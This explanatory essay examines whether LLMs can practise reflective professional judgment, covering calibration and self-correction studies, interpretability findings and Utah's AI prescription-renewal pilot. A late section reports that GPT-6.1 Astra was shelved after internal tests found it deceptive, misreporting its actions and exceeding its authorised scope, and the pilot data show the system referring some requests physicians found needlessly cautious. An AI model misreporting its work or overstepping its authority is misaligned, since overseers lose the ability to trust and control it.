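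### Knowing when an answer may be wrong

A practitioner who notices trouble should become less sure of her judgment. She is well *calibrated* if she is right about 80 per cent of the time when she says she is 80 per cent sure, and likewise at other levels of confidence.

To test LLMs for this, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were ones that no model could know the answer to, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular corner in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score:

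B = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25 per cent confidence each time averages 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was among the newest models.

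The near tie at the top makes the models' self-knowledge look better than it was, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7 per cent of the questions right and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7 per cent confidence every time. Telling its good answers from its bad ones lowered that score by only about 0.04. The volunteer got 70.5 per cent right and would have scored 0.208 in the same way, so self-knowledge lowered the score by about 0.10. This volunteer was better than the model at knowing which answers to doubt, though one person can't represent people in general. Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a model knows, as *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found when it gave models the same material in both multiple-choice and open form.

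The confidence that smaller models state is much less reliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that a model's internal activity carries one signal related to whether its answer is right and a separate one for the confidence it states. A model may therefore contain information about its own reliability that it does not report to the user.

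### Deciding when to ask someone

The night nurse rang the doctor because she thought the decision was beyond her. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies the same choice in LLMs that can either act on a prediction or pass the case to a person. If p is the chance that the prediction is right, the model should ask for help when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

If a mistake is ten times as bad as asking, the model should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time but is 95 per cent confident will go ahead when it should ask, while an underconfident model will ask unnecessarily. Both faults occurred, and models differed in how readily they asked. Training a model on worked examples that reasoned explicitly about uncertainty and how bad a mistake would be compared with asking worked best. The model then made nearly optimal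 choices, even in subjects that its training hadn't covered.

Developers can teach an AI system to defer, at least where someone has put numbers on the harm from mistakes. On a ward, usually nobody has done that, so the nurse has to judge how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

### Seeing the case differently

Low confidence can show that a diagnosis may be wrong, but a practitioner has to see which detail doesn't fit to know what is wrong with it. *MedEinst* (2026) gave LLMs medical cases in which one piece of evidence rules out the familiar diagnosis, and sorted their failures into three kinds. Suppose a model's diagnosis is that the night nurse's patient is merely sleepy, but the notes mention that he can't remember his wife's visit. The model might never mention the visit, mention it but still rank sleepiness as the likeliest explanation, or invent a reason why sleepiness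 would wipe out the memory. The third kind of failure was associated with more advanced models such as GPT-5. Schön described the same habit in professionals who explain away their failures by calling someone a "problem tenant".

Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, rarely corrected their first answers in a study of mathematics problems, although this training ought to make them better at reconsidering. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) identified where each of eight models first reached an answer and examined what it wrote afterwards. Over 90 per cent of these later reflections repeated the previous answer, right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra text made up between 17 and 48 per cent of what the models wrote, but raised their accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage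 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas Schön would advise the reverse.

This doesn't show that the models never reframe. A model that tries an approach, drops it and finds a better one before reaching any answer has done something like what Quist did on his tracing paper, and Kang and colleagues counted that as part of the first attempt. They also found that training on examples with more reflections made models more accurate, mainly by improving their first answers.

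In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched models' reasoning for changes of approach in more than a million attempts at maths problems, crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. Only about 6 per cent of attempts contained one, and those attempts were usually less accurate than the rest. But when the researchers told a model to reconsider the problems on which it had been most uncertain, its accuracy rose, by 8.4 percentage points on one set of maths problems. The models' uncertainty seems to have been a usable sign of trouble, but one they didn't act on without prompting. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, so larger ones may do better.

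### Correcting mistakes without help

Early research on self-correction was discouraging. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes a study in which LLMs asked to find and fix their own reasoning errors without outside feedback tended to make their answers worse. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues that found no convincing success for models prompted to give themselves feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

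Part of the trouble was that models overlooked their own mistakes in particular. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors either as part of a model's own answer or as someone else's text. On average, models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in someone else's text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3 per cent. *Cross-Context Review* suggests having the model check its work in a fresh conversation, so that the work appears to come from someone else.

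Newer results are better but mixed. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), having models review their answers improved accuracy on every test when the results for all the models were combined, but it also made some correct answers wrong. This happened to at most 2.1 per cent of all answers on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, but to as many as 13.25 per cent on two very hard sets of questions.

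Some of the apparent gains may come from reformatting answers rather than correcting them. A model can get the answer right the first time but write it in a form that the scoring program can't read, then get credit when it fixes the format. *The Calibration Floor* found that this explained most of the apparent effect in models with up to 12 billion weights and, provisionally, in one larger model.

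*SIRIS* (2026) tested whether 13 models could tell when errors in a computer simulation made its recommendation wrong. The models had to keep the sound recommendations, overturn the others, and then review their choices. During review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, so Terra gained almost nothing. GPT-6 Astra was good at overturning bad recommendations from the start, but it also rejected some sound ones. Its review mainly restored these. Clinicians who override a formula too often have the same problem, because they see imaginary exceptions as well as real ones.

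Schön's practitioner learns from the situation, which "talks back" when she acts on it. LLMs can get similar feedback, for example by running a program they have written and reading the error message, but they may not use it well. In *CCTU* (2026), models had to use software tools within set limits, and a checker told them in detail which limits they had broken. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 per cent of its errors. The other models corrected fewer than 60 per cent, with OpenAI's older o3 at 19 per cent. Letting a model reason at length before trying again helped some models and harmed others, apparently because those models put more effort into defending the wrong approach.

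### Learning from the result

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested whether LLMs could follow their own advice. They asked eight models to write trick questions of a type psychologists use. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each question the models wrote needed one right answer and a tempting wrong one, and couldn't copy published examples.

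Only 59 of the first 256 questions the models wrote (23 per cent) met the rules. The researchers told each model which questions had failed, had it explain why and write advice to itself, and gave it that advice when it tried again. The share of acceptable questions rose to 44 per cent. But in 97 of the 120 failures that the researchers classified, the model made the same kind of mistake again. For instance, a model might explain that it had copied a published question and then copy another. The eight models tested are now old, and the exact figures are uncertain because the questions were marked by three LLMs that agreed only moderately with human markers.

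Those models at least had their advice in their input. Whether a model still has it after the conversation ends depends on how developers build the system. They normally fix an LLM's weights after training. If the model is written as f(x, w), using it changes the input x but not the weights w. Anything a user tells the model stays in x for the rest of the conversation. A program can also save notes and add them to x in later conversations.

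Suppose a hospital's model misses internal bleeding in a patient who takes a beta blocker. If someone saves a note about the error, every copy of the model can read it the next night, which is faster than any nurse could pass on the lesson. But the note contains only what someone managed to put into words. A nurse who had missed the same bleed might also get slightly better at noticing pale, quiet patients, in a way she couldn't write down. The hospital could store whole cases instead of lessons, and the model might pick up an unstated pattern from them, but only while the cases were in its input. Developers would have to retrain the model to build the pattern into the network.

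Stuart Dreyfus thought that a learner improves by feeling her successes and failures. Training a model is roughly similar, since each error changes the weights, but it takes place before the model is used on the ward. The weights do not change during a year of use there, whereas a nurse gains another year's experience.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

LLMs readily give reasons for their answers, but researchers need independent evidence of how a model reached an answer to check whether those reasons are true. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a simplified copy of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The copy's parts respond to recognisable things, such as a number ending in 9, and the researchers traced how these parts influenced one another.

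When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One path estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other calculated only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model needed both paths to reach 95, because the estimate also allowed sums such as 91 or 94, and the second path gave only the last digit.

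The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95, but the researchers had found the model using a different one. They think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through the gradual adjustment of its weights.

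Like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, Claude gave a plausible explanation instead of the real one. The neonatal nurses gave better explanations when they were interviewed carefully, but Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude only one brief question, so their example doesn't show whether more questions would have led to a more accurate answer.

It is also a single example from one model, and the researchers say their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they could check part of it. The component for "6 plus 9" also helps the model predict that volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 came out in 1995. When they replaced that component with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the component handles the last digit.

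A false explanation of how a model did a sum does no harm, since anyone can check the answer. It would matter more if a model advised leaving a quiet patient until morning and cited his normal blood pressure, when it had been influenced by how casually someone had written the notes. A doctor might then disprove the stated reason without examining what had influenced the advice.

### Does written reasoning produce the answer?

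Claude gave its account of the sum after answering. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers has a better chance of being accurate, because the text becomes part of what the model works from. One way to test whether a passage matters is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. Kang and colleagues did this to prepare their training examples, cutting the reasoning off at one of the answers the model had reached along the way and having it finish from there. The model gave a different answer in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases, so on these problems the later checking, however thoughtful it looked, had almost no effect on the answer. They had chosen problems on which the model had already reached the right answer more than six times, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

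A model's explanation of its own mistake may be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compared what six leading models wrote about their errors with how accurate and confident they were in separate conversations. The explanations did not always match the behaviour, and someone who read only one conversation could not tell whether they did.

### What a model can report about itself

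Some of a model's reports depend on its internal state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's internal activity that it can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word, next or later, on average across a thousand texts. They call the activity made up of these patterns the J-space, which accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

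Most of the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and it named soccer. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" before it answered, it named rugby. In a test of introspection, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it detected. In most trials it reported the word whose pattern they had added, such as "lightning".

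That is evidence of a link between the model's reports and its internal states, but a report can still be false. When the researchers implanted nothing and began the model's reply for it with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". The word wasn't random, because the pattern for "elephant" had been active while the model read the question, but the researchers hadn't implanted it.

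Other tests distinguish between information the model can report and information it only uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

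Some knowledge enters the J-space only when a question calls for it. The model can break lines of text at the right width without any pattern for a number appearing in the J-space. If someone asks how long a line is, such patterns appear and the model gives a figure. In a person, Chuma and colleagues would call such knowledge contingently tacit. The shortcuts Claude uses in addition may be harder to access, though the study of those shortcuts used a different model.

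The researchers also suppressed the strongest patterns in the J-space. The model could still answer most multiple-choice questions, but it lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that needed two steps of unspoken reasoning. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once. Written reasoning can therefore help a model reach an answer, even though the text that follows a first answer often contributes little.

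The method picks out patterns by their effect on the model's words, so they would be expected to affect what the model reports. Their effect on unspoken reasoning is more informative. When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. The method also misses many ideas that have no single-word name. The paper's title refers to a theory that people are conscious of whatever the brain makes available to many of its processes at once, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model experiences anything. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but they are not fully independent of it, since Anthropic's researchers revised it partly in response to their questions.

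### How much of this is reflective practice?

If one of the better LLMs of 2026 had the night nurse's notes, it could probably give a usable estimate of how likely it was to be wrong, and a hospital could train it to call someone when that estimate was too high. It could also consider other explanations for the man's silence, and there is a fair chance it would revise its judgment if a doctor reported that his abdomen was rigid.

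An AI system advising a doctor would be less dependable at spotting for itself the one detail that ruined its first diagnosis, or at correcting its mistakes without also giving up some correct answers. It might give good reasons that the doctor could check, but they would be weak evidence of what had produced its advice. Unless someone retrains it, it does not get the lasting change in skill that a practitioner gets from a case, although notes can give it the lesson if somebody can put that lesson into words.

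## Whether AI systems should be granted professional discretion

An organisation could be satisfied with an AI system's skill and still require it to get approval before acting. Some philosophers think organisations should require this, because a machine cannot be committed to its decisions or answer for them. Some doctors would rather let AI systems earn discretion one task at a time, as trainees do, and Utah is trying this with repeat prescriptions. The companies that build LLMs already train them to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

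### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that computers are good at *reckoning* but lack *judgment*. Reckoning means working out results from data, such as a diagnosis from a chart. Judgment also requires a commitment to the world the data describe. Rousse and Scapini quote his description of judgment as thinking that is "reliable, just, and committed". If a chart records a patient as sleeping peacefully when he has lost consciousness, a nurse with judgment stops believing the chart as soon as she sees him, because she cares whether she is right about *him*.

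Applied to professional discretion, the distinction supports this argument:

- Anyone who decides cases that rules do not settle needs judgment.
- Judgment requires a commitment to getting the case right.
- AI systems reckon, but they are not committed to anything.
- Conclusion. Nobody should leave such cases to an AI system.

The first premise is ambiguous. It could mean that a decision-maker without commitment will make more mistakes, which is a claim about skill that can be tested against results. For example, an AI system might accept an error in a patient's chart that a committed nurse would notice. But a system trained to compare the chart with the patient's monitor could catch the error without caring about the patient, and a devoted nurse could miss it at the end of a double shift. The premise could also mean that patients deserve a decision from someone who cares about them, however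 accurate the alternative. In that case, the argument shows only that skill is not enough, and leaves open whether AI systems have it.

A critic could say that commitment matters only because it makes people check their work, so a system that reliably checks has everything the patient needs. Smith's defenders can answer that trained caution covers only situations like those in training, whereas a person who cares will also look for new ways she might be wrong. This is a good reason to distrust AI systems in unfamiliar cases, but a weaker one where thousands of similar cases come in every week and someone tracks the results.

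### Who answers for the decision?

Rousse and Scapini object on different grounds. They say a professional who delivers work makes several promises with it. An engineer who hands over software promises that it will work as agreed, that she will help to repair it if it doesn't, and that she will make amends if the failure is her fault. No current AI system can make and keep such promises, so a person has to.

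This objection can apply even if the AI system is the more skilled of the two. Rousse and Scapini describe an accountant at a restaurant chain who had ChatGPT write code that she could not have written herself. She caught the code's mistakes by comparing its reports with accounts she knew well, and in Rousse and Scapini's view she is the one who must take responsibility for the results.

They concede that it is an empirical question whether future AI systems could take part competently in relationships of this kind. But they hold that people could never hand over all responsibility without removing themselves from the conversations in which others interpret their concerns. They quote Hannah Arendt's remark that in a fully developed bureaucracy "there is nobody left with whom one can argue".

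A company could answer for its AI system as organisations already answer for other machines that can't answer for themselves. If a lift falls, its owner pays compensation and an inspector investigates. But an AI system, unlike a lift, makes decisions about people. A patient who has been refused a drug wants to know why, and the company may have little to offer except the system's own explanation, which is weak evidence of what produced the refusal.

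The reply therefore works well for compensation and repair but less well for reasons. On balance, the objection rules out discretion for AI systems that nobody answers for, but not for every system that acts without approval.

### Decisions that need a person

Susienka (2026) goes further in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She argues that in some cases a decision by a machine would itself be an injustice, even if human experts agreed that it was the right decision. Her reasoning is roughly that decisions about a person's fundamental interests, especially life and liberty, must respect that person's dignity. She holds that this requires a moral agent who shares the person's vulnerability to own the decision, or "bear the moral weight" of it, and that a machine can't do so.

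Suppose a program decides that a mother should lose custody of her child, and every expert agrees. In Susienka's view, the mother still has a complaint, because nobody who could suffer such a loss has taken responsibility for imposing it on her. Susienka says this concern goes deeper than accountability for mistakes, so a company's promise of compensation would not resolve it. Better AI would not resolve it either, because her argument does not depend on bias, inaccuracy or a lack of explanations.

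One difficulty is that human decisions can be just as empty. A judge who signs forty orders in a morning without reading them hardly bears the weight of any. Insisting on a person could also do serious harm. If judges wrongly removed children in 10 cases out of 100 and a program did so in 2, keeping the judges would mean that eight more families in every hundred wrongly lost a child so that a moral agent could own the decision. Susienka replies that people should improve how they treat one another, and that turning to AI means giving up on this. That is a fair response to the problem of careless judges, but it would be harder to defend to the eight families.

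Her argument is strongest for sentencing or custody and has little bearing on a repeat prescription for hay fever tablets. In *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Pasquale (2019) makes a broader claim about health care and education. He argues that people who want to substitute AI for professionals reduce a job to behaviours triggered by a stimulus and aimed at a predetermined goal. Real professionals, he says, integrate facts with values, and the demands of a case with those of society. This is true of many consultations, but professionals also do tasks whose goal is fairly settled. Those who favour granting discretion task by task can start with these.

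### Licensing an AI system like a doctor

Hospitals let a trainee do a task alone once she has shown, under supervision, that she can do it safely. They don't first determine what goes on in her mind. Supervisors could apply the same procedure to an AI system if they can observe its work, limit its tasks and withdraw permission.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and three colleagues proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 that generative AI products in medicine be licensed in much the way that states license clinicians. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, they think American rules for medical software suit tools with one manufacturer and one narrow job, such as classifying lung lesions. A generative AI product can do many jobs, and one company may have built the underlying model, another adapted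 it and a third added extensions.

| Stage | Clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Degree, national exams and supervised training | Tests of specific competencies, then a supervised "residency" in selected health systems |
| Scope | Approved services, with a stated degree of autonomy | Approved functions and patients, with a stated degree of autonomy |
| Local permission | Hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | Hospital committee grants privileges and can switch the system off |
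| Upkeep | Continuing education and periodic tests | Updated tests every year, and reports on results with patients |
| Discipline | Board can fine, retrain, suspend or strike off | Board can order changes, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the licence |

Liability would depend on how independently the system acted. The supervising clinician and her institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, and the system's developers would be liable for lower-risk functions that it performed more independently.

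*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, applies entrustment directly to AI. One of those colleagues, Olle ten Cate, introduced entrustable professional activities (EPAs). The paper proposes judging an AI tool by its ability, its integrity (transparency and honesty) and its benevolence (whether it accords with ethical principles), and it proposes a scale of entrustment specific to AI. The tasks it covers are in medical education, such as screening applications to medical school, not patient care. Humility, which ten Cate looks for in trainees, isn't a separate item on the list. Perhaps it should be, because an AI tool that can't tell when an application is unusual needs someone else to notice.

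The weak point in both proposals is the comparison with trainees. A doctor who passes her exams can usually do many related things that nobody tested, because people's abilities tend to go together. An AI system's abilities are more uneven, so passing a test is weaker evidence that it can do anything else. Its developer can also change it overnight. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly alter a product after a health system has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again.

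Supporters can reply that an AI system's licence should cover a narrower range of tasks than a doctor's. Licences would also need to require new tests after every significant change to a model, because annual tests would miss updates made between them. With those amendments, the proposal looks sound for tasks with measurable results. Testing can't make anyone answerable for a system's decisions, so for that the proposal depends on liability rules.

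### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

Utah's experiment is a practical test of granting discretion by task. The state's contract with the company Doctronic is listed as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although all the parties signed it in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing laws against the company for 12 months, with one possible extension, as long as the company keeps to the terms, but it did not declare the AI system a doctor.

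The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

A patient first proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The system checks her prescription against Surescripts, an electronic record of prescriptions. It then asks about her condition, how well the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If the answers meet clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal; otherwise it passes the request to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist who receives the prescription.

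Human review is meant to decrease in three phases. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone. From then on, they check between 5 and 10 per cent of renewals each month. Press accounts describe the thresholds differently; Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, for example, gives the first as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The phases resemble the levels of supervision for a trainee, except that the contract defines them by the number of patients. The contract requires the company to measure how often physicians agree with the system, but doesn't state what rate of agreement would justify moving to the next phase.

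Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases and its leading diagnosis in 81 per cent. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription. According to Becker's Hospital Review, one founder, Adam Oskowitz, called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but a study of agreement with human clinicians can't show that the system is safer than they are.

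### What the first results show

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published scale of medical risk to analyse the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and reported that they carried no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

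It published results for the first five months in May 2026. The state's figures, as reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, work out like this for every 100 requests:

| The system's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | About 66 | About 6, wanting more information |
| Pass to a physician (28) | About 19 | About 9, finding it too cautious |

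Physicians therefore agreed with 91 per cent of the proposed renewals and about 85 per cent of all the system's decisions. Some reports give a figure of 97 per cent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and that in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 91 per cent figure is fairer, because this procedure could only raise the rate of agreement. Second physicians might have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved, but they did not review those.

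The results show less than they seem to. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask a patient about her fainting spells, they would have had no reason to object. The results also don't show how often two physicians would agree about the same requests, or whether ordinary practices would have done better.

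The pilot also has too few renewals to reveal rare harms. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in its first phase after seven months. If one renewal in 1,000 seriously harmed a patient, the chance of seeing no such harm in 250 renewals would be 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent, so a clean record at that stage would be only weak evidence of safety.

### The medical board objects

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They complained that nobody had consulted the board beforehand, and argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription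 Renewals* (2026) adds that physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient and check for other problems.

This disagreement is partly about whether renewal needs discretion at all. Doctronic's proposal described renewal as routine and guideline-based. If guidelines settled every request, the system would need no discretion, and nobody would have to appeal to tacit expertise to defend it. The board considers each renewal a new decision to continue treatment. Each description fits some requests. There is little to decide when a man has used the same hay fever spray for ten years, but if a woman on blood pressure tablets reports feeling "a bit dizzy sometimes", someone has to judge whether that is a side effect.

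The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. But in a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted part of the criticism. It admitted that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not her kidney function, blood pressure or recent doctor's notes. An emergency doctor who lacks those records can at least examine her. The office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in managing long-term illness, which is what the pilot does.

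The office defended the pilot by comparing it with existing practice. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue without much individual review, and Utah pharmacists are already allowed to supply an emergency refill from their own records. The comparison is fair, since some patients would otherwise get no renewal. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular source of primary care. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment.

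The office argued that the list of eligible drugs already excluded those for which records matter most. In the same document, it proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring current laboratory results before the system renewed the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. All three were on the original list. If a renewal depends on a kidney test, the patient's record matters, so the office's specific proposals undermine its general argument.

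### Who answers in Utah?

The contract preserves an injured patient's right to sue. But Doctronic's published terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Yet the company had taken out malpractice insurance at launch, and according to Becker's Hospital Review, the policy held the system to a physician's standard.

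In May the state proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. The state argued that Doctronic was in practice "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure", so it should accept the duties that come with exercising that judgment. This reasoning is close to Rousse and Scapini's.

The state also agreed not to discipline a physician whose only role is to be named as the prescriber on renewals that the system authorises. In the first phase, a physician at least reviews each request. Later, a patient could receive a prescription in the name of a doctor who has never heard of her and whom the licensing authority has promised not to discipline. The company could still be sued, but exposure to lawsuits is only one part of answerability.

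The state has improved some of the oversight since the launch by beginning an independent review and forming a working group with the medical board. Federal regulators have so far not intervened, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to. By October, Utah had added pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also signed on.

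### What developers ask of their models

Utah's contract is meant to leave the AI system little room for choice. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes the character and conduct the company wants them to have. In it, Anthropic instead generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, and suggests that Claude consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position.

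Anthropic's argument begins with P1, the premise that rules do not settle every case. An LLM receives requests that nobody foresaw, and a rule written in advance will handle some of them badly. Anthropic also claims that training a model to follow a narrow rule may teach it the wrong lesson. A model trained to recommend a therapist whenever a user is upset, even when this won't help, may learn to put protecting itself above helping people. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to argue around, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

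OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, relies more on a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Some of OpenAI's rules bind every business and user, while others are defaults that they may change. The difference is one of emphasis, since OpenAI's models still have to judge what an instruction is meant to achieve, and Claude also has to respect limits set by the businesses that use it.

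Neither document is evidence that the resulting judgment is good. Developers can also fail to pass on the priorities they intend, as Buyl and colleagues found when an LLM trained on people's choices ranked principles very differently from those people. Nor can a developer give a model a professional's standing by telling it to act like one. For example, Anthropic can shape how Claude handles a question about blood pressure tablets, but only a public authority can let it prescribe them.

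### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

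Meanwhile, it had become less likely to stop before finishing a job. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said that it remains difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The night nurse's situation shows why. If the doctor doesn't answer, she can ring again, or ring his senior. If she takes a drug from the cupboard and gives it to the patient herself, she is also pushing through an obstacle, but that obstacle is a limit on her authority. A model rewarded for finishing its task has to learn to tell such limits from obstacles it may push through.

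This matters more for discretion than an ordinary mistake would, because a model that doesn't keep to its limits can't safely be given discretion, even if it decides well within them. The inaccurate reports make the problem worse, since a supervisor who relies on them won't find out what the model did. Ten Cate wants trainees to be honest for the same reason.

Someone who favours cultivated judgment could point out that this was one model, from a company whose published approach relies on ranked instructions, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failure of Anthropic's method. But Anthropic's approach needs a model to recognise the limits of its authority just as much as OpenAI's does, because a conscientious professional also knows where her authority ends. OpenAI withheld permission when the evidence was poor, which resembles good entrustment practice, but it was judging its own product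 by its own tests.

### Should an AI system renew prescriptions?

Suppose a woman in rural Utah wants to renew her prescription for amlodipine, a blood pressure drug she has taken for six years. The prescription has run out, and the nearest doctor is two hours away. A man in the same town wants to renew apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Whether an AI system should have discretion over these requests depends on the same six conditions that apply to a professional.

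The evidence of *skill* is reasonable for her request. She has been stable on the drug for years, and if the system misses a symptom such as swollen ankles, a doctor can usually correct the mistake at her next visit. The evidence isn't good enough for his request, because a wrong renewal could kill him and the right decision may depend on a kidney test result that the system doesn't have.

The system did fairly well on *knowledge of its limits*. It passed 28 per cent of requests to a physician, and when physicians disagreed with these referrals, they thought the system had been too cautious. But Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, which makes *loyalty* important. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, so it has a financial reason to do this. A doctor who charges for appointments is tempted in the opposite direction, to call in patients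 who don't need to come. In either case, the patient needs the threshold to be set by someone who has no stake in the decision.

*Respect for the client's ends* is easier here than in most of medicine, because a patient who asks for the same drug again has usually decided that she wants it. If she would rather try to lose weight and stop taking tablets, she needs a different conversation and can ask for a physician. The state has given *authorisation* for this task only and can withdraw it at any time.

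Utah's arrangement met the *answerability* condition least well. The state's proposed changes to the terms of service would help, but a patient also needs a named person who can look at her case, explain the decision and reverse it. A physician who had accepted that duty could do this without approving each renewal in advance.

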